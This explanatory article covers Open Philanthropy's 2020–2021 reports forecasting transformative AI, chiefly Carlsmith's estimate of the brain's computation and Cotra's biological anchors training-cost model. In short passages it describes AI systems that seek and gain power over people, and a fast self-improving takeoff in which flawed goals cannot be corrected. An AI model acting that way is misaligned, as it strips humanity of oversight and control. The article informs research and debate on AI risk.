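# Open Philanthropy's worldview investigation reports and the moderate AI risk picture, 2020 to 2021

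## Why a funder wrote reports on the future of AI

Open Philanthropy was a grantmaking organisation in San Francisco that helped very rich donors decide where their money would do the most good. Between June 2020 and June 2021, its researchers published six long reports bearing on the future of artificial intelligence (AI). They tried to estimate when AI might become powerful enough to transform the world economy, how fast the economy might then grow, and how likely such systems were to take control away from humanity. They used explicit models and probabilities to address these questions, which people had mostly argued about in words.

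Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, which recommends charities based on evidence of what they achieve, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017), and changed its name to Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. When it announced the change, Coefficient Giving (2025) said it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away over $4 billion, and that the two had committed to spending the vast majority of their wealth within their lifetimes. Other donors supplied little until recently. For most of its history, according to Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), the organisation "operated primarily as outsourced staff for Good Ventures". The practical purpose of the reports was therefore to help decide how to spend Tuna and Moskovitz's fortune.

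Open Philanthropy began by comparing causes, rather than starting with its founders' interests as many foundations do. It judged each cause by its importance (how many individuals a problem affects, and how deeply), its neglectedness (how little philanthropic money already goes to it) and its tractability (how much additional money could achieve). A researcher can estimate the importance of malaria or lead poisoning by counting deaths. In the mid-2010s, the advanced AI systems that might pose a danger did not exist, so estimating the importance of that cause required a forecast.

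### The 2016 estimate

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder who led the organisation for many years, published such a forecast in May 2016, when he announced that AI risk would be a major priority for the year. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) put the chance of "transformative AI" within 20 years (by 2036) at 10% or more. He was fairly confident that a maximally thorough investigation would arrive at 10% or higher, and highly confident that it would arrive at 1% or higher.

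Transformative AI (TAI) means AI that causes a change comparable to or larger than the agricultural or industrial revolution. That definition leaves much to judgement, so Karnofsky added more concrete tests, and meeting any one of them is enough. An AI system would qualify if it could do all the work of human scientists in developing another technology that transformed the world. It would also qualify if it could do the jobs that made up most of the world's full-time employment or wages in 2016, at roughly the cost of hiring people. Surveillance, autonomous weapons or another AI-centred technology would qualify if it drove a transition of that size. None of these tests requires consciousness or the full range of human abilities.

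Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a stricter standard. Tom Davidson, who wrote two of Open Philanthropy's six reports, used the term for software that can match any human at virtually every cognitive task at no greater cost. An AI that only sped up chemistry and biology might be transformative without being AGI. The difference matters when comparing the reports because they do not all forecast the same event.

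Karnofsky acknowledged that his evidence for the 10% was thin. In the best available survey of AI researchers, the median answer implied a 10% chance of machines able to do most human professions by 2024, and the mean answer implied the same chance by 2034. He suspected that the respondents had answered without much thought, and he gave more weight to long conversations with three technical advisers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, who had been listing the main unsolved problems in AI. No problem on the list clearly required decades of trial and error, and several looked as if they might share a solution. The advisers were close friends of Karnofsky's and early in their careers. Most of the conversations were undocumented, and he did not expect the post to convince outsiders.

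Karnofsky wrote that without this forecast, AI would probably still have been a focus area, but not such a high priority. In a companion post, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he explained that a 20-year window is urgent for a funder because philanthropy often takes decades to produce results, especially when it builds up a field of research. The forecast also made the work seem more tractable. He had long suspected that technical safety work would be wasted because AI methods would have changed beyond recognition by the time anyone needed it, but a real chance of transformative AI by 2036 weakened that objection. He judged the stakes to be so much higher than those of the US policy causes he had studied that they more than made up for a 90% chance of irrelevance over the period. Few others were funding such work. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial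 intelligence* (2015) put the annual budgets of two of the main institutes, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, at about $1 million each.

Karnofsky gave no figure for the size of the danger. He expected the effects of AI to be good on the whole. He thought a globally catastrophic accident was not very likely, though perhaps likely enough to matter given the stakes, and he noted that the people he consulted disagreed widely.

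### Sudden or gradual takeoff

Part of that disagreement concerned the speed of "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from modest to very great capability. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, took seriously a takeoff lasting days to months. In this scenario, an AI good enough at AI research would improve its own design, each version would be better at improving the next, and a single project might pull far ahead before anyone could correct a mistake in the AI's goals. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who also advised Open Philanthropy, argued for a more gradual takeoff in a 2018 essay. He expected that before anyone builds an AI that is superb at improving AI, someone will build one that is merely decent at it, and that this weaker system will already be changing the economy. His test for a gradual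 takeoff was whether world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Even this "slow" takeoff is fast by ordinary standards, since doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% in recent decades.

The two pictures call for different grants. If takeoff is sudden, safety researchers must finish most of their work in advance and largely in theory. A gradual takeoff would let them experiment on weaker systems and would give governments some years of warning. Karnofsky had already written in 2016 that rapid and unexpected progress would make every other AI risk harder to manage.

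The stakes were exceptional on either picture because an existential catastrophe was possible. The term covers human extinction and any other event that permanently destroys most of humanity's potential for a good future. A permanent loss of control to AI systems could therefore count as one even if people survived.

### From one man's estimate to a research programme

Tuna and Moskovitz planned to give away their fortune, so annual giving would eventually have to rise steeply, and by 2018 the organisation's staff needed to decide which causes should receive the increase. The staff divided giving among "worldviews", each a mixture of moral commitments, rules of thumb and beliefs about the facts. The long-termist worldview prioritises protecting humanity's whole future, while near-termist worldviews prioritise helping people, or people and animals, in ways that are more familiar and easier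 to verify. The case for heavy long-termist spending relied on the claim that AI might transform the world fairly soon, which was still based mainly on Karnofsky's conversations.

In *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019*, Karnofsky announced a remedy, tentatively called "worldview investigations". Researchers would identify debatable beliefs that drove the choice of causes, study the arguments on both sides, and publish the results so that outsiders could criticise them. His example was the 2016 belief that there was a "nontrivial likelihood" of transformative AI by 2036. He added that it would be a major benefit if the work changed the organisation's views.

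Ajeya Cotra, who investigated that belief, explained the motive in the 80,000 Hours interview *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*. (80,000 Hours is a careers advice charity, and Open Philanthropy was its largest donor.) She said Open Philanthropy wanted to settle the matter instead of deferring to advisers, and that AI timelines, meaning forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive, seemed the most urgent of the factual questions that could change where the budget went. It is harder to establish whether the finished reports changed how the money was spent.

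The work went slowly because the questions cut across neuroscience, economics, computer science and philosophy. Each researcher had to learn several literatures while knowing, as Karnofsky wrote in *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020*, that they would "never be truly expert in any of them". The team had started on a number of questions about AI risk, but narrowed its focus to whether there was a strong case for a reasonable likelihood of transformative AI within a couple of decades.

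### The six reports

The earliest of the six reports fell outside that narrow question. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), published on 15 June 2020, used estimates of world economic output from 10,000 BCE to 2019 to examine whether the pattern of past growth pointed to an explosive future. Karnofsky's later review of the year listed it separately from the reports on AI timelines.

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, published on 11 September 2020, Carlsmith (2020) asked how fast a computer would have to run to perform tasks as well as a brain does, given the right software. This speed is measured in FLOP/s, the number of floating-point operations per second. A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in a format similar to scientific notation.

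A developer must also train an AI system before using it, by running it over and over while adjusting it. The total number of FLOP this takes is the system's training compute. Carlsmith gave the example of an image-recognition system that uses about 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP to classify one picture but took about 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP to train, a billion times as much. Cotra built on the brain estimates to ask how much training compute a transformative model would need and when someone could afford it. She posted her draft, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, on 18 September 2020, and readers soon shortened it to "bio anchors".

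Cotra's method is an example of the inside view, which means forecasting something from how it works. An outside view sets most of those details aside and relies on how similar cases turned out. Davidson took the outside view in his report on "semi-informative priors", dated 25 March 2021. He considered what probability to assign to AGI by a given year, knowing little more than how long researchers had been trying to build it and how other ambitious research efforts had fared.

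Carlsmith wrote another report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, in April 2021. He asked how likely it was that, by 2070, AI systems would seek and gain power over people in unintended ways, on a scale that amounted to existential catastrophe. In his second report, which Open Philanthropy dates to 17 June 2021, Davidson returned to Roodman's subject but focused on AI. He asked whether AI able to replace most human workers could push world economic growth to around 30% a year.

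### How the researchers worked

Cotra had expected to write a fairly simple evaluation of the technical advisers' arguments, but complications kept turning up. The draft came to more than 200 pages. In *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, she later dated the main work to May 2019 through July 2020, with an internal review before publication. She told 80,000 Hours that an academic field teaches its members what counts as a finished piece of work, and that she and her colleagues had no such standard for deciding when to stop.

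Carlsmith's brain report shows the procedure most fully. He consulted more than 30 experts, most of them neuroscientists, and published notes of the conversations once the experts had approved them. Colleagues and outside specialists, including six unnamed neuroscientists, commented on drafts. He acknowledged that his training was in philosophy, that his literature reviews were incomplete, and that the experts who agreed to talk were plausibly more sympathetic to low estimates than their field as a whole. Davidson sought outside reviews of both his reports. One review, *Review of "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2020), dates from December 2020, three months before that report came out. Several economists reviewed his growth report, some of them sceptically, and he published links to their reviews and to his exchanges with them.

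This was more open than most foundations try to be, and it let critics find the exact assumption they rejected. But it was not independent peer review, in which an editor can refuse to publish. The brain report grew out of arguments that Amodei had suggested, and Cotra's report grew out of discussions with Amodei and Christiano, so one of the people behind the 2016 estimate also helped to frame the research meant to test it. Both authors stressed that their projects had since broadened and that the conclusions were their own.

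Those conclusions were usually subjective probabilities, also called credences. A credence of 10% in an event expresses how confident a person is that it will happen, not how often such events have happened. An unprecedented event has no such frequency. Two careful people can look at the same evidence and hold different credences, which is one reason the authors laid out their reasoning.

The name on a report matters because its views are the author's and not necessarily Open Philanthropy's. Cotra (2020) warned on the opening page of *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* that the work did not represent Open Philanthropy's "institutional view". In *Draft report on AI timelines*, which announced the draft, Cotra asked readers not to spread its key graphics on social media because many of the numbers were still in flux. In an October 2024 guide to its staff's writings on AI, Open Philanthropy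 went further and wrote that it had no institutional view on AI: "no such view exists".

Readers nonetheless combined the separate arguments into what can be called the moderate picture. On this view, powerful AI is likely this century, was probably still decades away as of 2020, will arrive gradually, and carries a roughly 5 to 10% risk of catastrophe. No single author argued for all of it. The idea of gradual arrival owed more to Christiano than to any of the six reports, none of which took the speed of takeoff as its main question. Davidson did not devote a report to that subject until 2023.

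## How much computation the human brain performs: Carlsmith's 2020 report

Carlsmith wanted a speed in FLOP/s that would be enough for every cognitive task a human brain can perform. He defined a task by its inputs and outputs, so it does not matter whether the computer is conscious or works the way a brain does. His examples included taking a description of a complex software problem and writing code that solves it within an hour, and earning a perfect score within six hours on new problems from the Putnam, a very hard mathematics contest for undergraduates.

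Simulating a brain is a different task and might take much more computation. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated in 2008 that emulating the brain's individual molecules would take 10<sup>43</sup> FLOP/s, but a system could presumably write code without reproducing every molecule. The report also did not aim to find the lowest sufficient speed. In a shorter summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, Carlsmith (2020) compared the problem to planning a bridge when only one other bridge exists. An engineer who counts the old bridge's bricks learns that, say, 100,000 are enough, but not how few a better design would need.

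Carlsmith's estimate also leaves out the difficulty of creating the software. Earlier writers such as Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil had based their AI forecasts largely on when computers would match the brain's processing power, and critics replied that hardware achieves nothing without the right program. Carlsmith accepted this point. He also assumed that the computer would have enough memory and could move data quickly enough, which is a significant assumption. When the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich ran a brain simulation, he lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the strengths of its connections, so he had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every step.

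Carlsmith made his estimates in four ways. He counted the brain's mechanisms, compared parts of the brain with artificial systems that do similar work, used the brain's energy supply to look for an upper limit, and considered how much information the brain can move around. He gave the first method the most weight.

### Counting synapses and spikes

A neuron signals by firing a brief electrical pulse, or spike, which travels down a long fibre to junctions called synapses. There it can trigger the release of chemicals that make the next neuron more or less likely to fire. Carlsmith reasoned that a process inside a cell can affect what the brain does only if it changes the signals the cell sends to other cells. A model that reproduces those signals can therefore leave out much of the cell's chemistry.

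The brain has roughly 10<sup>11</sup> neurons and between 10<sup>14</sup> and 10<sup>15</sup> synapses. If each neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second on average, the basic calculation is:

10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second = 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> spikes arriving at synapses per second

10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> arrivals per second × 1 to 100 FLOP per arrival = 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s

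The firing rate is lower than in many earlier estimates, which often assumed about 100 spikes a second. Carlsmith preferred the lower figure mainly because spikes use a lot of energy. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that an average of 1.8 spikes per second per neuron would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Electrodes may also miss neurons that rarely fire, which would inflate the recorded averages.

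The low figure of one FLOP per arrival assumes that a spike raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by a set amount, which a computer can represent with one addition. The high figure of 100 allows for complications. Rahul Sarpeshkar, for instance, allotted 40 FLOP to the way a synapse's effect changes over about 20 milliseconds.

A model must also work out when each neuron fires. Because the brain has at least a thousand times more synapses than neurons, this might seem a negligible extra cost. But spikes are rare, while a model may have to update every neuron a thousand times a second or more, whether or not anything has arrived. The cost depends heavily on the model of the neuron:

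| Model of a neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 10<sup>11</sup> neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Simple unit from an artificial neural network, updated every 10 milliseconds | 100 | 10<sup>13</sup> |
| Izhikevich's simplified spiking model, updated every millisecond | about 10<sup>4</sup> | about 10<sup>15</sup> |
| Hodgkin-Huxley model, which tracks the flow of ions, updated every 0.1 milliseconds | about 10<sup>6</sup> | about 10<sup>17</sup> |

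Carlsmith thought the Hodgkin-Huxley model was more detailed than necessary, and expected many computational neuroscientists to agree. He used it as his high estimate, so his range for firing decisions was also 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s. The two ranges don't independently confirm each other, because he had started from one FLOP per arriving spike and then noted which complications an extra factor of 10 to 100 would cover.

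Carlsmith acknowledged that the result is also sensitive to the choice to count computation at a synapse only when a spike reaches it. If a model had to update every synapse each millisecond, it would need at least 10<sup>17</sup> to 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s, even at one FLOP per update.

### Dendrites, learning and glia

Dendrites are the branches on which a neuron receives most of its inputs. Those inputs can interact in complicated ways, and the branches can produce spikes of their own. Simple models leave this out and treat dendrites as wires leading to the cell body. Carlsmith thought dendrites were probably the largest source of uncertainty about how much computation firing decisions require.

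Dario Amodei suggested a reason to expect dendrites to add only modestly to the computation, based on their tree shape. For a neuron with 1,000 inputs, adding them up takes 1,000 FLOP, and applying a non-linear function to the total might take another 10. If the inputs are instead divided among ten branches, each with its own non-linear function, and the results are combined at the cell body, the total rises only from 1,010 to 1,120 FLOP. A tree cannot have more of these branches than it has inputs, so the computation can grow by a factor of about 11 at most. The argument is weaker, however, because it assumes that the model already processes every input at every time step. Carlsmith's own estimate does not assume this, and he conceded that computing 100 or 1,000 branch functions per neuron at every step could raise it by a factor of 100 or 1,000.

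The strongest evidence for a high estimate came from David Beniaguev and colleagues, who in 2020 trained an artificial neural network to imitate a detailed computer model of one cortical neuron. The network needed seven layers, which by Carlsmith's calculation takes about 2×10<sup>10</sup> FLOP/s, or about 2×10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s for the whole brain. When they removed the currents associated with one type of receptor from the neuron model, a network with a single hidden layer was enough.

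Carlsmith gave this result limited weight. It came from a single unpublished study, its authors thought a smaller network might work, and they were predicting voltages and individual spikes with a precision that the brain's performance may not require. He added that a system can be hard to predict without being as capable as the computer needed to predict it. A hurricane, for example, cannot do everything a supercomputer can. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed a direct test, teaching a living neuron a task such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would have been very strong evidence against the simple models.

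The computation needed for learning is harder to estimate because neuroscientists disagree about how the brain learns. Under one classic family of rules, a synapse strengthens or weakens according to the activity on either side of it, which takes perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP per update. Gradient descent, the usual way of training artificial networks, roughly doubles the computation needed to run the network. Many biological changes are also slow. In adult mice, only 3 to 5% of the small spines on dendrites appear or disappear over two weeks. For these reasons, Carlsmith allowed 1 to 100 FLOP per arriving spike for learning, which leaves the overall range unchanged. Konrad Kording, one of the neuroscientists he consulted, suggested that the brain might also be adjusting its ion channels, which considerably outnumber synapses. Carlsmith did not rule out such possibilities, but he did not think ignorance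 about learning was by itself a reason to expect a high number.

Carlsmith's answer on glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, has firmer support. Glia do more than maintain the brain: in zebrafish, some appear to detect that the animal's actions are failing and prompt it to change its behaviour. But there are only about as many glia as neurons, not ten times as many, as was once claimed. If modelling a glial cell took as much computation as modelling a neuron, including the relevant types would less than double the estimate. One study estimated that a non-neuronal cell uses only about 3% as much energy as a neuron, which also makes it unlikely that glia perform most of the brain's computation. Carlsmith had less evidence about electrical synapses, which pass current directly between cells. They are fast, and a model might have to update them constantly. He left them out of the estimate mainly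 because neuroscientists seemed to treat them as minor.

The whole range may also be too high. Carlsmith imagined applying his method to a V100, a graphics chip made by Nvidia, without knowing how it worked. Counting one FLOP per transistor per clock cycle would give 2×10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s, about 200,000 times what the chip can perform. Counting synapses could overestimate the brain's computation in a similar way. Experiments suggest that the activity of thousands of neighbouring neurons varies along only about ten dimensions, so a model of groups of neurons might be enough. Carlsmith found these arguments more persuasive than the arguments for a higher number.

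Neither side could point to a working example. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and researchers had mapped their connections by 1986, but by 2020 nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations. A lack of computing power did not seem to be the main obstacle.

### Comparing parts of the brain with artificial systems

One can avoid some of these uncertainties by finding a part of the brain whose work a machine can already do, measuring how much computation the machine uses, and scaling up to the whole brain. Moravec did this with the retina, the layer of tissue at the back of the eye that begins to process images. He assumed that each of its million output cells needs the equivalent of ten edge or motion detections per second, at 100 calculations each, which gives 10<sup>9</sup> calculations per second in total. The whole brain is 1,000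 to 1,000,000 times larger than the retina, depending on whether one compares neurons, synapses, mass, volume or energy use, so Moravec's figure implies 10<sup>12</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> calculations per second for the brain.

The retina does more than detect edges and motion, though. For example, it can anticipate where a moving object will be and adapt to changes in light. Newer neural networks that predict the firing of its output cells would need 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s for the whole retina, which implies 10<sup>16</sup> to 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s for the brain. These retina figures are at least 10,000 times Moravec's. Part of the reason may be that Moravec estimated the computation needed to perform a useful function, while the networks reproduce the exact signals. Carlsmith treated the higher figures as only weak evidence that his main range was too low.

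Carlsmith also based an estimate on image recognition. EfficientNet-B2, an image classifier, takes about 10<sup>9</sup> FLOP to label a picture and is roughly as accurate as a person on a standard test with 1,000 categories. People can recognise about ten images a second, so matching that rate would take 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP/s. In his middle case, he assumed that truly human-level classification would take 100 times as much computation, and that classification occupies 1% of the visual cortex, or 0.01 to 0.1% of the brain. The whole brain would then need 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s. Other assumptions gave results from 10<sup>13</sup> to 3×10<sup>17</sup>. He called the inputs "very made-up" and doubted that the share of the cortex was a meaningful quantity.

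### Limits from energy and communication

The brain runs on about 20 watts. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit at body temperature takes at least about 3×10<sup>-21</sup> joules. The brain can therefore erase at most 7×10<sup>21</sup> bits per second. An ordinary FLOP on 8-bit numbers erases at least eight bits, so a computer with the same power and temperature could perform at most about 10<sup>21</sup> such FLOPs per second.

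This would be a strict ceiling only if the brain computed as ordinary computers do. In theory, a machine can do complicated calculations while erasing almost nothing, if it keeps enough information to run each step backwards. Most of the experts who discussed the point with Carlsmith doubted that the brain does this, because its components are large, warm and wasteful. A typical spike in the cortex uses more than ten billion times the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. Paul Christiano was very confident that the brain needs at least ten molecules of ATP, its chemical fuel, to do work equivalent to one FLOP, which would lower the ceiling to about 2×10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s. Carlsmith acknowledged that the limit therefore depends on judgements about biology as well as on physics.

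Carlsmith gave the least attention to estimates based on the brain's communication. Christiano estimated that the brain moves about 10<sup>11</sup> bytes per second over short distances, compared with 10<sup>12</sup> for a V100 chip's memory. If the brain's ratio of computation to communication is similar to the chip's, its computing power is no greater than the chip's 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s. However, if each synapse stores about one byte, matching the brain's memory would take 3,000 to 30,000 V100s. AI Impacts, a research group, compared the rate of spikes crossing synapses with supercomputers' performance on a standard test of how fast they search a network. Using the supercomputers' usual ratio of communication to computation, it arrived at 10<sup>16</sup> to 3×10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s. Carlsmith had not checked these estimates and put little weight on them.

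### The 10<sup>15</sup> estimate

Carlsmith concluded that 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, given the right software. He put the chance that more than 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s is required at under 10%, but could rule out little of the millionfold range between those figures. He gave a separate median estimate, also around 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, for the computation needed to run one specific type of brain model, though a system that worked on different principles might need less.

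Computers of that speed already existed in 2020. Ten V100s, at about $10,000 each, matched the central estimate on paper, and Japan's Fugaku supercomputer, which cost about $1 billion, could perform 4×10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s. Carlsmith guessed that 8-bit numbers would be precise enough to represent the effect of a spike. A single Nvidia A100, introduced the same year, uses about 250 watts and has a peak speed of over 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second at low precision, and later chips are faster.

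If the estimate was roughly right, hardware was already fast enough to run a system as capable as a person, but nobody knew how to produce the software. Cotra's report addressed the cost of training it. Critics would question whether the brain is any guide to what a machine needs.

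## When training a transformative model becomes affordable: Cotra's biological anchors report

Cotra thought that Moravec's and Kurzweil's forecasts were too early because they left out the cost of finding a program to run on a computer as fast as the brain. AI developers in 2020 mostly found programs by training them, so she estimated when someone could afford to train a transformative model.

Her forecast rests on one comparison. Training is affordable in a given year if the computation required is no greater than the computation available:

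requirement with 2020 methods ÷ gains from algorithmic progress since 2020 ≤ FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on the largest training run

Cotra made a single best guess of the computation available in each year. She was much less sure how much computation training would require, so she gave that a probability distribution. The chance that training is affordable by 2040, for example, is the share of that distribution at or below the computation available in 2040.

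Cotra defined a transformative model as a single trained model that would speed up economic growth tenfold if people ran many copies of it. The world economy would double every two and a half years instead of every 25. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI safety research, she said that transformative AI could arrive in other forms, such as a collection of specialised systems. She used a single model because it was concrete enough for her to estimate its cost.

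She also told Filan that she started from biology instead of extrapolating from AI's past progress because people disagree about how to measure that progress. Someone who counts the share of jobs already automated may conclude that human-level AI is a thousand years away, while someone impressed that machines can see, hear and use language may expect it within a few years. Computation can at least be measured in a standard unit. Epoch AI, a research group that published a visual guide to the report in 2022, also saw reason to focus on computation because many successful neural network designs were decades old and had worked well only once researchers had enough computing power.

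### From brain speed to training cost

Cotra made six estimates of the training requirement, each based on a biological quantity, and called them anchors. Three of them, the neural network anchors, account for most of her forecast. These three use the same calculation with a different value for one input.

The calculation starts from Carlsmith's estimate of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s for the brain, which Cotra raised to 10<sup>16</sup> for a model built with 2020 methods. Human designs tend to be less efficient than natural ones. An eye, for instance, has a higher resolution than a camera, is smaller, and takes fewer resources to make. She put the typical gap at about a factor of 100, then reduced it to 10 because a transformative model could do without some of the brain's abilities.

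Cotra used existing systems as a rough check. AlphaStar, which the AI company DeepMind trained to play the strategy game StarCraft, used about as much computation as a bee's brain, and Cotra found it reasonable to call the two about equally sophisticated. The blogger Scott Alexander, who explained the report in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022), could not tell which abilities the comparison referred to.

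The 10<sup>16</sup> figure is the number of FLOP per "subjective second", the time a model takes to process as much material as a person does in one second. For a language model, that is the time it takes to process three or four words. Running the same model a thousand times faster does not change its FLOP per subjective second.

The next step is to estimate the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. In a typical network, each parameter accounts for 1 to 100 FLOP every time the network runs. Cotra thought that 0.1 to 10 runs per second would be enough, since people speak about 2.5 words a second and take about a quarter of a second to react. Together these ranges give 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> parameters. She chose a median of 3×10<sup>14</sup>, towards the lower end, because developers would try to keep the number down to reduce the data they needed. OpenAI's GPT-3,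 the best-known language model of 2020, had about 10<sup>11</sup>.

Larger networks need more data. Cotra assumed that the number of data points grows as a power of the number of parameters, *P*:

data points = *K* × *P*<sup>α</sup>

If α is 1, doubling the parameters doubles the data needed. Theoretical results pointed to a value of about 1. Experiments with language models suggested 0.37 or 0.74, depending on how the researchers measured the need for data, and experiments on a wider set of problems suggested 1.39. Cotra settled on a median of 0.8. Her central estimates imply about 10<sup>13</sup> data points for a model with 3×10<sup>14</sup> parameters. If each data point takes *H* subjective seconds of experience, the cost is:

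10<sup>16</sup> FLOP per subjective second × 10<sup>13</sup> data points × *H* subjective seconds per data point = *H* × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP

The medians in the report are higher, at roughly *H* × 3×10<sup>29</sup> to *H* × 3×10<sup>30</sup>. Cotra multiplied probability distributions, which can give a different answer from multiplying their midpoints. The number of data points is also less certain than the calculation suggests. In a worked example for a smaller model, Cotra used 1,700 × *P*<sup>0.8</sup>, which would give more than 6×10<sup>14</sup> data points at the size of a transformative model.

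### Effective horizon length

*H* is the effective horizon length, the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change has improved a model's performance. Cotra called it her biggest source of uncertainty. A language model's prediction of a word can be checked at once, so its horizon is about a second. A model learning StarCraft might play for ten minutes before it wins or loses, and one learning mathematics might work for an hour before its answer is checked. In natural selection, the feedback comes after months or years, when an animal has either reproduced or failed to. Each of these periods counts as one data point, so a skill with a one-hour horizon takes 3,600 times as much computation to learn as one with a one-second horizon, if nothing else differs.

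Filan asked whether this was just another way of describing noisy feedback. Cotra distinguished the two by whether the work can happen in parallel. If an image classifier gets feedback on only one in ten of its answers, it needs more images, but it can process them all at once. A robot learning to make coffee has to walk to the kitchen before it can put the pot on. She was willing to assume that future tasks would be about as noisy as existing ones, but she expected horizons to lengthen. Models trained on Atari games in 2015 looked ahead about seven seconds, while by 2020 models playing StarCraft and Dota, another strategy game, looked ahead by minutes.

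In July 2020, Cotra expected that models trained with horizons of a few minutes or less could automate or greatly speed up more than 5% of human labour by value, including customer service, routine programming and some factory work. But she doubted whether such models could transform the economy.

Cotra argued that a transformative model would probably have to learn new skills about as quickly as a person, and that models trained with standard methods learn slowly. GPT-3 had processed text that would take a person about 3,000 years to read, yet it was much less useful than a person in nearly every job that relies on language. AlphaStar had played StarCraft for the equivalent of 400,000 years, whereas a professional player trains for a few years. Since the standard methods had not become dramatically more efficient over decades, she expected researchers to use them to train a model that had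 its own, better way of learning, an approach called meta-learning. Evolution seems to have produced quick learners by selecting over many generations, each lasting months or years, so she started by assuming a horizon of months or years.

Meta-learning had achieved little by 2020, and Cotra used her formula to suggest why. She assumed that a model able to learn an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person would have a horizon of one hour and be between a bee's brain and a mouse's in size. Training it would take about 2×10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, which would cost $200 million at optimistic 2020 prices. Nobody had a good reason to spend that much on it, so the lack of success did not prove the approach impossible.

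She also saw several ways researchers might shorten the horizon. People can reward behaviour they expect to be useful later, as parents do when they praise children for brushing their teeth. A model might learn short steps of reasoning and chain them together, or learn arithmetic on small numbers and apply the same rules to large ones. Some long-term skills may also be simple enough to learn from a few examples. OpenAI's Dota system had a horizon of about two minutes, but it beat human players in games that last about 20 because its excellent fast combat made up for mediocre strategy.

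A transformative model would probably need a mixture of skills with different horizons, and small changes in the mixture have very large effects. In one of Cotra's illustrations, the horizons run from one second to about 32 years in tenfold steps. A fixed fraction of the training data goes to the shortest horizon, the same fraction of what remains goes to the next, and so on. The average horizon is 15 minutes if the fraction is 0.8 and 4.4 years if it is 0.2.

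Cotra therefore split the neural network estimate into three anchors. The short horizon runs from one second to about 17 minutes (with a middle value of about 32 seconds), the medium from there to about 12 days (about nine hours), and the long from 12 days to 32 years (about one year), all in subjective time.

Later experiments supported the form of Cotra's equation but did not settle which value of *H* a transformative model would need. *The effect of horizon length on scaling laws* reports that the computation needed for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, also rises as a power of model size, with a similar exponent. The multiplier can vary a lot between tasks.

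Effective horizon length also differs from the "time horizon" that researchers later used to track AI progress. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the evaluation organisation METR, cites Cotra's concept as earlier work but measures how long humans take to do the tasks that a finished model can complete. A model might complete a day-long task after training on much shorter ones.

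### Anchors from a lifetime, a genome and evolution

The lifetime anchor is based on the computation a brain performs while a person grows up. At 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s for about a billion seconds, or 32 years, that comes to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, only ten times what DeepMind used to train AlphaStar. Cotra multiplied this by 1,000, partly because existing models needed far more experience than people do, and partly because babies may be born with knowledge that a model would have to acquire. Training with the resulting 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP would still have cost only about $10 billion in 2020. She doubted that such a valuable product could cost so little without some company having already built it.

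She applied this argument to every anchor. She ruled out requirements below the 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP used to train AlphaStar and reduced the probability of those between 10<sup>23</sup> and 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, with the largest reductions at the bottom of that range. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and raised its median to about 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP. The short-horizon anchor lost about 10%, and the others lost less than 5%.

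For the genome anchor, Cotra kept the brain-based speed of 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP per subjective second but replaced the number of parameters with the number of bytes in the human genome, about 7.5×10<sup>8</sup>. Evolution searched among compact genomes that produce large brains, and perhaps researchers could do something similar. She assumed a horizon of one to 32 years because evolution received its feedback over generations. Her median estimate was 3×10<sup>33</sup> FLOP.

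Cotra doubted that anyone could soon design such a network, which would have to perform millions of FLOP per parameter where ordinary networks perform 1 to 100. She found it more plausible to treat the genome as evidence of how much long-horizon experience an ordinary network would need. But because a mouse's genome is about as large as a human's, even this version implied that a model that learned new video games as quickly as a person should have cost only two or three million dollars to train. Researchers had tried meta-learning and had not produced such a model.

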